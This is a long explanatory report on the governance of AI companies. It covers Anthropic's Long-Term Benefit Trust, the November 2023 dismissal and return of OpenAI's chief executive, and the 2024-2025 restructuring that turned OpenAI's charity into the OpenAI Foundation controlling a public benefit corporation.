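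The Trust also lost two members. Matheny left in December 2023 over a possible conflict of interest, and Christiano resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Neither had a successor by the end of May. AI Lab Watch regarded them as the two trustees with expertise in AI safety, and complained that Anthropic had not announced Matheny's departure when it happened. Anthropic later began listing its directors and trustees on a main page of its website, which made such changes easier to notice.

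The trustees' unfilled board seats may have weakened the protection that the certificate gave the Trust. If the 75% rule counted only sitting directors, the three members of the four-person board whom the trustees had not elected were enough to approve a change to the Trust's rights. They would still have needed the shareholders' votes, and there is no sign that anyone tried. The trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board from November 2024 but did not do so until April 2026, which was still within the four years that Anthropic had originally promised.

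### Doubts about the design itself

Even if every agreement had been published, the most important objection would have remained, which is that directors elected by the Trust might act much like the others. Israel told TIME that they owe the same duties to Anthropic's shareholders as the other directors do. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. TIME gave the directors' duties to shareholders as one reason for his confidence. It concluded that the Trust had limited influence because its directors would face much the same incentives as the rest.

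That conclusion goes a little too far. Every director has the same legal duties, but the trustees decide whether the directors they elected keep their seats, and Anthropic's case for the Trust was that this would change how those directors behave. A PBC's directors also have wide legal discretion to put safety ahead of profit, and boards can normally dismiss a chief executive. Still, Anthropic's two messages are hard to reconcile. It told the public that the Trust was for extreme events, but reassured investors that the board would not dismiss its chief executive, which is the most extreme step a board can take against one.

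Readers of AI Lab Watch's post argued about whether investors had more power than the trustees, regardless of the formal documents. One thought they must, because Amazon and Google would never have invested billions in a company that might stop work for months or years. Others replied that investors often accept a real chance of losing everything if the likely gains are large enough, or that Amazon and Google may have thought a long pause unlikely. The investment alone does not prove much. Anthropic's need for more money is a better reason for concern, because investors don't need votes to refuse to join the next funding round.

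The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of what they know about it. Their agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit. The right to ask is broad and the exceptions are sensible, but the first trustees all had demanding work elsewhere, and they could not ask about a problem that nobody had mentioned to them. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising the Trust enough oversight to spot violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for making more capable models safe. AI Lab Watch welcomed the promise but thought it was worth much less than seats on the board.

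When AI Lab Watch posted the same criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader made the more general objection that few boards of any kind are very effective and outsiders can rarely tell which ones are. By this reasoning, people should expect the Trust to be mediocre until they see strong evidence otherwise, even if its documents look excellent. By the end of 2025, the only public evidence was a handful of appointments, and there was no known case of the trustees forcing Anthropic to do something its leaders opposed.

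Daniel Colson, who directed the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic seemed to have done a good job on its structure and had a better one than OpenAI. But he thought no company's structure was good enough for governing AGI, and he called such arrangements "extremely illegitimate". He wanted governments to issue binding rules instead.

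## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

### How four directors removed Altman

Six people sat on the board that Friday morning. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In 2019 outsiders had outnumbered executives five to three, but after several departures each group had three seats.

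Sutskever's vote was therefore decisive. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record). He said this was not feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The directors used two legal powers. The charity's bylaws let a majority of them remove a fellow director in writing, without a reason, a meeting or a warning. The directors also controlled the company beneath the charity, so they could replace its chief executive. OpenAI didn't disclose the vote, but a majority of the six-member board required at least four votes, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley must all have agreed. They removed Brockman from the board too. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company by then,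 but it had no vote on these decisions and got only a few minutes' notice.

OpenAI (2023) announced that its board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to the company, this had hindered the directors' work, and they no longer had confidence in him. The announcement included no example of what he had said or concealed.

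### From Friday to Wednesday

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, pieced together the next five days from press reports. The directors told Altman of their decision on a video call at noon on Friday, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The company had announced that Brockman would keep his job, but he resigned that day. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and its new leaders, but it privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors.

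OpenAI's executives also argued with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever testified that Toner had said something like this, even more directly. Her point was defensible under charity law, because the directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose and the company was only a means to it. But she was speaking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case.

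That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. He did not know which company had approached the other first, but recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly. Both he and Toner say there was a call with Anthropic. After the transcript of his testimony came out, Toner wrote that she had not arranged the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

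By Sunday Murati, the interim chief executive, was trying to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the training company DeepLearning.AI. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join the company to lead a new AI research team.

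On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The number of signatures later reached 745. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The board gave in, and OpenAI announced Altman's return on Wednesday 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

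Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors had enough votes to keep Altman out. No shareholder or court overruled them, and only they could elect their successors. This gave them bargaining power. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### Why the directors gave way

The threat by hundreds of OpenAI employees to resign together was easier to believe because Microsoft assured all of the company's employees that it had jobs for them. Microsoft also owned the computers that OpenAI's research ran on and had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so staff who moved might have been able to continue similar work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, reports that Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work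 would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Employees had a lot of money at stake too. OpenAI paid them partly in shares, which they could rarely sell, and Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of some of those shares. After the dismissal, outside investors started to withdraw from such deals and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned and closed in February 2024, valuing the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Assuming OpenAI issued no new shares in between, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier price was now worth about $2.8 million.

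Employees had money at stake, but they may have signed the letter for other reasons, such as admiration for Altman, fear for the company's research or a wish for an explanation. Their shares also made the threat to leave less credible in one respect, because employees who moved to Microsoft would have destroyed much of the value they wanted to protect. It is not known how many would have left.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing his shares. At the trial in 2026, he said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he then valued his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Unlike his explanation for changing sides, his criticism of Altman therefore went against his financial interest.

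### What the review found and the witnesses said

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm reported that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is limited, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not required to. OpenAI did not release a written report, so outsiders could not check the evidence. Altman rejoined the board that month, along with three new directors.

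Much more came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland. Toner testified by video that no single event had caused the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). For example, she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

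Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of email that disappears after it is read. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

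Altman rejected all this, testifying that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News. Musk's lawyer then listed four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to them or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman disagreed with them, the Mendocino Voice reported.

Four colleagues gave similar accounts under oath, which is substantial evidence, but their accounts were not fully independent. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon or several other people whose experiences he described, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. One section concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through an internal safety board before release. He admitted that he had known about this only secondhand, and said he had since learned the importance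 of firsthand knowledge. Toner's example is stronger because the directors experienced it themselves.

News reports of Sutskever's trial testimony differ. RTÉ reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had spent a year thinking about his concerns. His deposition fits Bloomberg's version better, because he said in it that he collected the screenshots after the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked for them.

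The accounts also differ on whether concerns about safety contributed to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter concluded from press reports that the directors had acted at least partly because they thought Altman was selling products too quickly and not being open about the risks, but WilmerHale found otherwise. When Toner publicly explained the dismissal in May 2024, she complained, among other things, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it looks, since directors who can't trust such information have good reason to worry about safety even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

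Fortune (2024) wrote that Toner's remarks alone could have been taken for the bitterness of a failed coup leader. But in the same month Jan Leike, a former senior safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint supports the view that OpenAI had a safety problem, but not the view that the board acted because of it.

### Did the structure fail, or did the board?

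The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in a December 2023 article that the episode showed how little a company's internal rules can do against a strong profit motive. According to Matteo Gatti's review of the article for the legal site Jotwell, OpenAI's investors had no formal say, but Microsoft could hire Altman and his team, which was much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The charity's rules bound the company but not its employees, who could take their knowledge somewhere without such rules.

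Tallarita did not think better drafting would solve this, because even if a company managed to write a contract that completely ruled out pursuing profit, investors would put their money into competitors with vaguer contracts. He still wanted companies to experiment, for example by appointing directors with more varied views. But for the gravest risks, he recommended government controls like those on nuclear weapons and dangerous biological material.

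*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard chapter, traces the pressure on OpenAI to its engineers and Microsoft, which it calls "superstakeholders". The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe how companies on the stock market shed their social commitments. A board that gives up profit risks a takeover by someone who won't, and directors often believe, wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. OpenAI had guarded against this pressure from shareholders, but it had also given its engineers and Microsoft claims on its future profits. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell or complain, while these groups could stop the company from functioning.

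Employees paid only a salary tend to be cautious, because they lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them a reason to favour the gamble. If shares had that effect at OpenAI, changing who votes for directors would achieve less than changing how the company pays its staff. The Harvard chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety targets, and raising cash for wages with bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. However, safety is hard to measure, some harms might not appear for decades, and few investors would want the bonds.

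The other explanation, which plenty of evidence supports, is that these particular directors did the job badly. They accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about what they meant and called the episode "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. They chose an interim chief executive who worked to reverse their decision. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Under the existing bylaws, the directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo, found a committed successor and prepared an explanation for staff and Microsoft.

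However, OpenAI's structure contributed to some of these mistakes. The outside directors relied on the chief executive for information about the company, and he sat on the board with them. If they had spent weeks interviewing his staff, he would almost certainly have found out. The Harvard chapter also speculates that the directors misjudged employees and Microsoft because they were far removed from the company's daily work and had no shareholders to answer to.

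The events of that week show that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive is not enough to make the dismissal last. But they can't establish how much each cause contributed, because the poor explanation, the share sale and Microsoft's offer all pushed employees in the same direction. If the directors had published solid evidence against Altman, perhaps half of the employees would have refused to sign, or perhaps hardly any. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) therefore went too far in treating the dismissal as the clearest evidence that every legal form OpenAI tried had collapsed under its need for capital. Still, the employees' and Microsoft's leverage looks like the harder problem, because a future board could prepare better but could not stop people from leaving or make a supplier stay neutral.

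Fried and Reiter concluded instead that directors who answer to nobody may do too much rather than too little. They compared OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, then gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter argued that the directors at both companies endangered investors and set back their own cause. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Murati, whom they describe as more concerned with safety, eventually left to start competitors.

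The comparison rests on only two cases, and its second half is weaker than its first. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he left in 2024, he said he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. He did not mention the dismissal, though it may still have played a part. The harm to OpenAI's investors was also brief, since the share sale at an $80 billion valuation closed about three months after Altman's return.

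## December 2023 to October 2025: the dispute over ending nonprofit control of OpenAI

After Altman's return, OpenAI began looking for a structure that would weaken or end the charity's control over the business. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in a series of letters beginning in January 2024 that OpenAI no longer operated as a charity and that California should dissolve it and give its assets to others. According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the charity's board and receive shares worth billions of dollars. Altman denied rumours that he would get 7% of the company.

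### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI published its proposal on 27 December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares with no cap on returns. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission.

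Some investors' contracts let them withhold promised money or take back what they had invested, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI described these terms of its latest funding rounds in a court filing quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan.

Under the plan, the operating company would become a public benefit corporation and "run and control" the business. The charity would exchange its interest for shares in that corporation, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The charity would then hire staff and fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI promised "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", but the charity would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

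OpenAI's need for money did not explain why the charity had to give up control. Investors objected to the caps on their returns and the unfamiliar shares, and OpenAI could change both while leaving the charity in charge. Not For Private Gain pointed this out in April 2025, and OpenAI adopted roughly that arrangement three weeks later.

### Whether the charity could sell its control

Former staff were among the first to object. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that having a rich but separate charity would make it easier for the business to become a normal company.

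Not For Private Gain developed the legal case in an open letter to the two attorneys general on 17 April 2025. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, along with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and law professors from Harvard, Columbia and UCLA. They argued that control of a leading AI developer directly served the charity's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. No price for that control could be fair, they said, because no amount of money would buy comparable influence elsewhere. They added that grants for health care might do a great deal of good but were not the charity's purpose. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

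The letter cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which a charitable trust wanted to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the court thought that even a premium for control would not make up for the loss. The case shows an attorney general can win such a lawsuit, although the ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California.

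OpenAI mainly answered that if it could not raise as much money as its rivals, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI first. This argument has some force, since control of a company that has fallen far behind would do little for humanity. The signatories replied that it assumed people would be better off if OpenAI won. The best reason to think so was that a charity with a duty to the public controlled OpenAI, and the plan would end that control. They also noted that OpenAI's Charter committed it, in some circumstances, to stop competing and help another developer.

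A coalition of California nonprofits, later called EyesOnOpenAI, was more concerned with the charity's assets. On 9 April it had petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to block the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and distribute them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. It modelled this proposal on the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the state let those insurers become for-profit companies only after their charitable wealth had gone to separately governed bodies such as the California Endowment.

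The critics therefore wanted different things. Not For Private Gain said the charity should keep control of the company, while Public Citizen warned that this control would protect OpenAI's managers from "any meaningful accountability". A commentary in CalMatters (2025) asked the attorneys general to separate the charity's wealth from OpenAI's commercial interests and give it to an independent nonprofit.

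OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers sent to Bonta in May, rejected the comparison with health insurers because those cases rested on a statute about health facilities. The lawyers also denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets, saying an independent valuation had found that the charity received a fair price for the property it transferred to the business in 2019. They pointed out that the Mozilla Foundation, also a charity, owns the company behind the Firefox browser. They described the charity's assets as "principally" its financial stakes in the business. They did not count control as an asset, and much of the dispute over a fair price was about whether it should be counted.

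### Musk's offer

Musk was already suing OpenAI when his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to both attorneys general in January 2025. Toberoff asked them to hold competitive bidding to find out what the charity's assets were worth, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (2025). On 10 February Musk, his AI company xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion in cash for the charity that controlled OpenAI.

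Until then no outsider had tested the price, because OpenAI was negotiating with the charity that controlled it. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* collects the figures newspapers had reported. In October 2024 OpenAI planned to give the charity at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. By late January the expected amount was about $30 billion. Musk offered $97.4 billion, more than three times as much, and Business Standard suggested that he might have raised the minimum OpenAI would have to pay. If the directors settled for $30 billion, an attorney general could ask why they had turned down Musk's offer.

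Still, the offer was a poor measure of the charity's value. Musk ran a competitor and had an interest in disrupting OpenAI's fundraising. Two days after he made the offer, his lawyers told a court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI halted the conversion (The Washington Times, 2025).

The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said in a statement that "OpenAI is not for sale" (Metz, 2025). OpenAI's lawyer wrote in a letter that the board rejected the proposal because it was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission" (Spectrum News 13, 2025).

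That was a legitimate reason to refuse, because a charity does not have to sell to the highest bidder. But it was hard to reconcile with the December plan. If who controlled OpenAI mattered enough for the charity to refuse $97.4 billion, then a fair price alone could not justify handing control to other shareholders either. The charity's control had become useful to the company's managers. The Financial Times reported that same month that OpenAI was considering giving the charity special voting rights, partly to fend off a hostile takeover.

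### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would stay in control after all. Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, under which the business would become a public benefit corporation, the charity would become a large shareholder, and the caps on returns would end. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

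Investors lost little under the new plan. According to The Information, OpenAI said the plan would still meet its commitments to Thrive Capital and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The plan also avoided a possibly long fight with Delaware.

A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" could mean much less than before. The charity would no longer manage the company directly, and the directors it appointed would have to balance the mission against profit rather than put the mission first. If the charity replaced directors who favoured profit, their successors would have the same legal duty. The attorneys general would also lose power, since their authority over the business depended on the charity's. The campaign asked that the new company's certificate include a clause putting the mission first, and that either the charity get stronger powers or there be another independent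 way to enforce the mission.

By the summer, OpenAI had published few details about the restructuring. Encode (2025) reported that more than 100 people and groups signed an open letter in August asking for greater transparency. OpenAI had also set up a commission of nonprofit leaders to advise the charity on its giving. As part of its litigation with Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of EyesOnOpenAI, for their internal communications and evidence of ties to him. Some of the nonprofits regarded this as intimidation.

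### What the attorneys general could have done

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had authority because OpenAI's charity was incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta had authority because California law lets him supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

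Neither needed to show that OpenAI had committed a crime. They could have asked a court for several things:

- an order blocking the restructuring, as Pennsylvania's attorney general sought in the Hershey case
- a ruling that the deal did not bind the charity because it clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets, which Delaware law allows even when disinterested directors have approved a deal
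- the removal of directors who had breached their duties
- a valuation of the charity's assets, or their transfer to other charities
- in the most extreme case, the charity's dissolution

The critics proposed most of these, and a court might have refused some of them. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit by the attorneys general could have cost OpenAI a lot of money by causing a long delay, because some investors could reclaim their money if the restructuring failed. This probably gave the two officials as much bargaining power as any statute did.

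Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. Bonta's investigation lasted about a year and a half. By January 2025 he had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). OpenAI gave formal notice of the final deal on 10 and 13 October 2025. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta on 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The terms kept the charity's right to appoint the company's directors and required those directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security.

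### Why they settled

The attorneys general presented these concessions as the reason not to sue. Jennings said she had wanted the mission to take priority over investors' interests, and the charity to keep control and be treated fairly in the exchange. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of the discussions and was better for them.

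The attorneys general probably had other reasons for not going to court. Once OpenAI agreed in May to keep the charity in control, they lost their clearest argument. OpenAI's lawyers had also held back arguments they could have raised in court about how far California's authority reached and which state's law applied. And winning could have hurt the charity, because the company would then have had to repay investors, and the charity's wealth was mostly its stake in the company.

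On the other hand, a successful lawsuit would have left the 2019 structure in place, which gave the charity more control than the settlement did. Bonta was also weighing more than the charity's purpose. The memorandum from the California Department of Justice (2025) opens with several paragraphs about jobs, offices and tax revenue, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reported that his approval followed "a heavy lobbying campaign". None of this proves that he settled for too little.

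### Was the charity paid enough?

The charity received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) complained that outsiders could not judge whether this was fair, because OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide or the details of the old caps. An invented example shows why the caps matter. Suppose they entitled investors and employees to the first $2 trillion of profit, leaving aside the warrant and the charity's small direct stake. If OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion, the charity gets $260 billion under the new rules and would have received nothing under the old ones. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion,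 the charity gets $2.6 trillion instead of $8 trillion. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the old claim was worth more on average as long as the $10 trillion payout had more than about a 5% chance.

People who expect AGI to be enormously profitable tend to think the charity lost badly. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* called the deal a relative win on governance but "an enormous loss on the profit caps". According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued before the deal closed that a fair exchange would leave the charity with more than half of the shares. In the deal's favour, the old caps were due to rise every year, and the charity's shares have value even if OpenAI is only moderately successful.

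OpenAI answered that the shares and the warrant together put the charity in position to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". Outsiders cannot check this without the warrant's terms.

OpenAI had promised in December and May that independent financial advisers would support the size of the stake, and Jennings had her own adviser, Moelis. But neither her announcement nor California's memorandum includes a valuation. The memorandum makes Bonta's agreement depend on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity, and states that he relied solely on information and assurances from OpenAI. He kept the right to act if that information was wrong.

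It is also unclear how much the two years of pressure increased the charity's share. The 26% it received is well above the 9% to 19% implied by reports in January 2025, but almost the same as the "at least 25%" reported in October 2024. The stake's value rose from $37.5 billion to $130 billion mostly because OpenAI's valuation rose.

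## October 2025: the terms on which the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation now chooses the directors who manage the business instead of managing it itself. One of the Foundation's committees can also halt the release of a model.

Most of the terms come from three documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what the Foundation promised Bonta. Jennings's statement of no objection contains nearly the same conditions, and OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation makes some of them binding on the company.

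### How the Class N shares work

The Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N shares. As long as it keeps them, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it can replace them at any time.

No shareholder other than the Foundation can appoint a director, but Not For Private Gain, citing the certificate, reported that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

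Investors would struggle to win such a vote against the Foundation, which also owned 26% of the ordinary stock when the deal closed. If every share carries one vote, they would need about 90% of the shares the Foundation doesn't own, and they could not win without Microsoft's 27%. OpenAI Group began with seven directors, so investors could remove two in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain still objected that investors could use the vote to remove directors they found too devoted to the mission.

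The Class N shares are separate from the Foundation's ordinary stock. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still control the board. This is useful for a charity, which can then sell stock to pay for grants. But by selling, the Foundation would give the buyers votes it could have used to protect its directors.

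OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

- amends its corporate governance guidelines
- changes the article of its certificate that states the mission
- agrees to a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and takeovers
- issues more Class N shares
- issues or creates other shares that can vote in electing directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
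- changes its certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately

These vetoes keep investors from taking away the Foundation's control without its consent. They don't prevent a change that the Foundation's own directors favour, and nearly all of those directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

OpenAI Group's directors now decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reported that, under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissal requires the votes of two-thirds of the non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk.

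The change is smaller than it sounds. In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, so a majority was five. OpenAI Group started with six non-employee directors, so four votes were enough, and Altman had no vote. If fewer than four agreed, the Foundation could replace those who refused.

### Who owns OpenAI Group

When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft owned roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. OpenAI says all these owners hold the same type of ordinary stock, so their stakes gain value at the same rate. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

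The Foundation's warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price, pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. For that to happen with the same number of shares, OpenAI Group would have to be worth over $5 trillion.

The higher the share price after 15 years, the more shares the Foundation receives. Suppose shares cost $100 today and a warrant lets the Foundation buy 100 shares at $1,000 each. If the price after 15 years is $1,250, the warrant is worth $25,000, or 20 shares at that price. If it is $2,000, the warrant is worth $100,000, or 50 shares. At $1,000 or less, the warrant is worth nothing. These numbers are invented because the real ones remain secret.

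Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution and might bias its decisions about releases. The risk is real but probably modest for any single model, because the payment depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. A delay of a few months should matter little unless it lets a competitor take a permanent lead.

OpenAI has since sold more shares at a much higher valuation, which reduces the earlier owners' percentages. It raised $122 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, Particle News reported. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% fell to between 22% and 23%. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake's value at close to $200 billion, which fits that range.

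Microsoft's percentage should have fallen too unless it bought new shares, so the 26.79% that Particle News reported probably dates from before the sale. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, which would dilute existing shareholders again if the company sold new shares.

Dilution does not affect the Class N shares, but it makes it slightly easier for the other shareholders to win a vote to remove directors. With the Foundation's stake at 22.5%, they would need about 86% of their shares to be voted for removal, instead of 90%.

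### When the mission outranks profit

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". On all other issues, they balance the mission against other interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

For example, when the directors decide whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, they must ignore the revenue they would lose by withholding it. They may consider revenue when they set prices or plan advertising. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

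The certificate does not define "safety and security", as Aguilar and Bracy noted. The attorneys general specified that the rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does in that role, and the board's own decisions on such issues. This helps in cases the committee takes up, but nobody has explained publicly whether the rule also covers issues such as a chatbot that encourages loneliness or a contract with the military.

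The rule also restricts the directors' reasons more than their choices. A director who believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI reaches AGI first can vote for a risky release without considering profit. It would be hard to prove that a director's real reason was money unless someone had written it down.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee that can halt releases belongs to the Foundation, and its members are Foundation directors. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can observe all meetings of that board and its committees. He also receives everything the board's directors regularly receive, along with any extra information they get about safety and security.

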